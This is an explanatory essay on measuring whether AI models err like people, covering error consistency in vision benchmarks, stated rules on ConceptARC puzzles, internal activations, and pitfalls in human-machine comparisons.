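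Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows how far two solvers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Let *c*ₒ be the share of items on which they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, solvers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ would be expected to agree on a share

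*c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Error consistency is then

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Two solvers who are each right on 90% of items would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.81 + 0.01). If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. On a test of 100 items, this means they share only two of the ten errors each makes, compared with one expected by chance.

| Errors in common, out of 10 each | Agreement | κ |
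|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. Suppose two solvers are equally accurate, and the second copies the first on a share *q* of the items and works independently on the rest. They agree on all the copied items and on a share *c*ₑ of the others, so *c*ₒ = *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*ₑ. Putting this into the formula gives κ = *q*. We would therefore see a κ of 0.11 if one solver copied the other on 11% of the items.

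The measure does not account for which wrong answer a solver gives. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, the two count as agreeing. A high κ also cannot prove that two solvers use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the analogy of two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different procedures. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

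People who use the same strategy still make careless mistakes on different items, so a shared strategy does not require their errors to match exactly. The κ between pairs of people roughly indicates how much agreement to expect from solvers of the same kind.

### Early networks made errors like one another's

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image networks on several kinds of picture, including images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. They counted the shape as the right answer for those images.

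| Pair | κ on the shape-and-texture images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks' errors resembled one another far more than they resembled people's. CORnet-S was modelled on the brain, with recurrent connections that let a stage process its own output again, but it made nearly the same errors as ResNet-50, which has no such connections. Newer networks that did better on ImageNet than AlexNet, which dates from 2012, made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on these images or on line drawings.

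κ is low on the shape-and-texture images partly because people and networks differed in accuracy. Klein and colleagues explain that κ cannot be high when one solver is much more accurate than the other, because the better solver must be right on many items that the other gets wrong. If a person scored 80% and a network 20%, they could agree on at most 40% of the items, and κ could not exceed about 0.12. Networks often chose the texture on these images and people rarely did, so their accuracies were far apart. That difference is good evidence of different strategies, but the low κ adds little further evidence.

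### Later and current vision models

A later dataset, from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), covers 52 models and 17 kinds of image distortion. Klein and colleagues reanalysed it to find out how much κ would vary by chance. People were still more consistent with one another than any model was with them, though a version of CLIP came closest.

The ranking of the models was much less certain, because each model's 95% confidence interval overlapped its neighbour's. The same problem affects Brain-Score, which ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain and uses error consistency as one measure. On that measure, any model ranked third to tenth could have been second. Even with 400 items, an interval for κ can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per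 solver and an accuracy of around 75%.

On *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images designed to be difficult for models trained on web-scale data, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) instead used correlation to compare error patterns on six chart-reading tests. When only items with valid responses were included, all the models agreed with people far less than two random halves of the human group agreed with each other.

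More recent models do better on at least one task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 other commercial systems, on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bears and bicycles. It compared the models with ten people from an earlier study, who had classified the same silhouettes and averaged about 72% correct.

Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those matched the error consistency between pairs of people, which averaged 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 was the closest to people, and the highest values were between 0.54 and 0.59.

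A model can score above 0.489 without being more human-like than people are, because a model whose errors fall between two people's can be more consistent with each of them than they are with each other. The most typical of the ten people had a κ of 0.616 with the rest of the group, so the leading models were within the human range.

It is harder to say what the other 30 accurate models lacked. High accuracy limits κ, although Athreya and Malladi treat the two as able to vary independently. A model that got 90% of the silhouettes right could agree with the group on at most 82% of responses, and chance alone would give 68%. Its κ could not exceed about 0.44, even if it failed only on the silhouettes that people found hardest. Some models may therefore have missed the human level because their accuracy was too high. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026)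 notes that, in general, κ is forced towards zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%.

Eighty silhouettes is also far fewer than the 1,000 items Klein and colleagues recommend, although comparing each model with ten people instead of one removes some of the noise. It is more certain that models with similar accuracy differ in how closely their errors match people's.

A model's similarity to people on one task was also a poor guide to its similarity on another. Athreya and Malladi ran three more tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three coloured marks. The correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. One network was among the closest to people in grouping colours but only average at picking the odd object out of three photographs.

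### The rules that people and models state

Error consistency cannot show what rule a solver used, but with the grid puzzles of ConceptARC, researchers can ask solvers to state their rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* compares the rules that three models stated with rules from an earlier human study. o3 had the best score, 77.1%, when it received the puzzles as numbers. The table shows the rules behind the correct answers when the models could also run Python code, which lowered o3's score slightly.

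| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

The last four columns are shares of each solver's correct answers. An unintended rule fits all the examples but is not the one the designers had in mind, while a wrong rule does not fit the examples. Unintended and wrong rules together accompany about 7% of people's correct answers, or about 9% without the human rules that nobody could classify, still far below o3's 27%. Almost all of this difference comes from unintended rules, since people and o3 stated wrong rules about equally often.

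We can also count a puzzle as solved only if both the answer and the rule were as intended. That gives o3 about 55%, Gemini 44% and Claude 44%. People get 54% if none of their unclassified rules were the intended ones and 68% if all of them were. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, so people would move from slightly behind o3 to well ahead of it, although the data do not strictly rule out a tie.

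A model might state a rule that it did not use. The researchers checked whether each stated rule described the grid that the model had produced, and it did in 92% to 98% of the classifiable cases with number inputs. This shows that the rules in those cases were related to the answers, but not that the model used them to produce the answers, because a model, like a person, could work out an answer in one way and describe it in another.

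Sorting the rules into categories also took judgement. Four people independently sorted 192 rules, and pairs of sorters agreed on an average of 84.8% of them. When the models attempted 48 puzzles three times, their overall scores were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. The percentages therefore describe each model's overall tendency, not a fixed strategy for a given puzzle.

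The earlier study kept people's rules only when their answers were correct, so we cannot tell how often people understood a puzzle but drew the grid incorrectly. People and models also received the puzzles in different forms. The researchers found that people used words such as "object" and "shape" more often, while models used "cell", "row" and "value" more often. They present this as preliminary evidence that models rely less on the idea of an object. But anyone given a table of numbers would probably write about cells and values, so the wording is weak evidence by itself.

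The puzzles fall into 16 groups, and the groups that people found hard did not reliably match those that models found hard. People did best on puzzles about cleaning up a pattern, with 89% correct, while both o3 (47%) and Gemini (23%) did worst on them. People did worst on counting puzzles, with 61% correct, but these were Gemini's best group, at 87%.

This looks like evidence of different strategies, but the answers also differ in size. Counting puzzles often need only a short row of cells, whereas clean-up puzzles require reproducing most of a large grid. People could copy the grid with a button, so the models may have understood the clean-up puzzles better than their scores suggest.

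When given the puzzles as pictures, Claude, like o3 and Gemini, stated the intended rule more often than it gave the right answer. Claude stated the rule on 14.4% of the puzzles and answered 6.9% correctly. Among the cases the researchers could assess, between 49% (o3) and 77% (Gemini) involved a visual mistake, such as misplacing an object.

All three models date from 2025, and the study did not use their highest reasoning settings. A preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, suggests that the problem persists. The researchers replaced the numbers that represent colours in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every rule unchanged.

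| Tasks | Run | Numbers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.5% | 13.5% |

They conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the numbers, but accuracy may also have fallen because the symbols are harder to process. A model may read several of them as one unit or associate them with computer code. A cleaner test would keep the digits but shuffle which colour each one stands for. If accuracy still fell, unfamiliar characters could not be the reason.

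### How models represent the puzzles internally

Researchers can also examine a model's activations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so a model has to apply any rule it finds ten times.

The best model tested, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The strict scoring explains some of this drop, since a model with an independent 90% chance of solving each grid would have only a 35% chance of solving all ten. Faulty puzzles are probably not the main cause, because the researchers checked every puzzle by hand and at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of them. The comparison covers only models, so we do not know how consistently people would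 apply the same rules.

Mondorf and colleagues then recorded the model's activations just after it read the three examples. To find out what these activations reflected, they compared a puzzle with two others, one that shared a given property and one that did not. They counted how often the puzzle that shared the property had the more similar activations. If the property made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time.

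Early in the network, similarity depended mostly on the layout of the grids. Later, it depended most on the operation the puzzle required, such as recolouring or moving an object. At its peak, the score was 73.4% for the operation and 64.5% for the designers' concept, such as "inside and outside". Puzzles with the same operation may also look alike, so the team repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar-looking grids. The score for the operation fell only slightly, to 71.6%.

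The model had therefore picked up something more general than the appearance of the grids, though it did not group the puzzles mainly as the designers had. Recolouring and moving are ordinary human ideas, and people might also group the puzzles by operation if asked, so grouping them this way does not make the model unlike people. Mondorf and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. They suggest changing the activations to resemble those for another operation, then checking whether the model's answers change to match. Without such a test, we cannot tell whether the groups affect the model's answers.

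In a separate experiment, the team trained a small network from scratch on the three examples from each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it solved all ten in 58.3%, more than any of the large models. Its failure after three examples therefore did not mean it could not represent the rules.

### Unfair comparisons can hide an ability

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), by Christina Funke and colleagues, examines three comparisons in which the design of the test affected the conclusion. One concerned how suddenly recognition fails. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until more than half of people could no longer name the object. They measured the *recognition gap*, the drop in recognition at that last step. If 90% of people recognise one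 crop and 20% the next, the gap is 0.7.

The average recognition gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked. But they had chosen the crops at the point where people's recognition fell sharply, which guaranteed a large gap for people, and there was no reason to expect a machine's recognition to fall at the same point. In a later study, the crops were chosen according to where a network failed, and the gap was fairly large for the network and small for people. Because that study's procedure for choosing crops also differed from Ullman's, Funke and colleagues repeated the test on a network with a procedure closer to his. Under these more equal conditions, the original difference disappeared.

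Another comparison used the task of deciding whether two shapes in an image are the same. Earlier researchers had suggested that networks need feedback connections for such tasks, because networks without them had struggled. Funke and colleagues trained a standard feedforward network, which has no feedback connections, and it did well. The earlier failures had shown the limits of particular networks and training conditions, not of feedforward networks in general.

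Their remaining case illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a network that succeeds at a task does it the way people do. They trained a network to tell images that contain a closed outline from images that contain only open lines. People can do this by following the line all the way round, but a network that could use only small patches of the image also did well, so the task can be done without following the whole outline.

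The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for two ways of judging language models unfairly by human standards. The first is to overlook test demands unrelated to the ability being tested, such as an awkward answer format, as with the models that understood ConceptARC's pictures but could not draw the answers. The second is to conclude that a model lacks an ability only because its method differs from the one people use.

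Their second point affects how we should interpret the unintended rules in ConceptARC. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* classes these rules as different from the intended ones, not as incorrect. In one puzzle, the task was to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule makes some sense, because shapes on top hide parts of those below, and it would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids.

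However, the rule would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly uncovered while a shape on top had a hole. As with the middle-colour puzzle, a few rearranged versions would expose the difference, and they would test a person who used an odd rule just as fairly.

### Good predictions can overstate likeness

Scores can also exaggerate how closely a model resembles people. Some researchers have proposed neural networks as models of human vision, partly because their activations predict how brain cells respond to the same pictures. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that even good predictions are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Because shape and texture usually go together in ordinary photographs, a network that relies on texture could predict the activity of brain cells that respond to shape.

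A network can get a good prediction score on ordinary images by using a human-like strategy or by relying on a feature that happens to appear with the relevant one, as grass often does with cows. The score does not distinguish between these explanations, so Bowers and colleagues called for experiments that change one factor at a time, as psychologists have done for decades. They argued that networks explain few of the results from such experiments.

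CORnet-S led on Brain-Score, and its designers described it as the best current model of a major visual pathway in primates. But its errors on the shape-and-texture images were much closer to ResNet-50's than to people's.

In one of many replies the journal published alongside the article, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses about vision, rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, the failure of one trained network counts against that network but does not refute the whole approach. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that the remedy lies in training data and learning algorithms. The texture results give this some support, since ResNet-50 chose shape much more often after training on repainted images.

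These replies give reasons to think that a future network could be a good model of human vision, but they do not show that a high prediction score is enough to identify one. The disagreement is mostly about how far researchers can reduce the differences between networks and human vision, and it does not weaken the case for controlled tests.

### When it matters that a model resembles people

A model that stands in for people needs to resemble them. Designers have begun to use models to screen charts before anyone reads them. They need a model that makes the same mistakes as their readers, because one that reads every chart perfectly would not find the charts that confuse people. Athreya and Malladi's results suggest that designers should check for this match on the specific task, because a model that resembles people in recognising shapes may not resemble them in grouping colours. Scientists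 who use a network to explain human vision need it to make the same mistakes as people and for the same reasons.

Whether a model's strategy is human-like also matters when people have to anticipate its failures. A supervisor who sees a new employee solve hard problems can usually trust them with easy ones of the same kind. If a model finds different problems hard than people do, the supervisor would have to test it on the easy ones too. Stated rules can help people predict its failures, but only if people can understand the rules and the model follows them.

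For many other jobs, such as processing invoices, the method only has to keep working under the conditions of use, so tests under those conditions are more useful to a buyer than a κ value.

Sometimes a model is more useful if its errors differ from people's. Suppose a radiologist and a model each read 1,000 scans, and each is right on 900. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 scans, and the model will be right on about 90 of the 100 that the radiologist misreads. If κ is 0.44, both will be wrong on about 50, and the model will be right on only about half of the scans the radiologist misreads. A second opinion can therefore help more when the errors are less similar, though someone still has to decide who is right when the two disagree.
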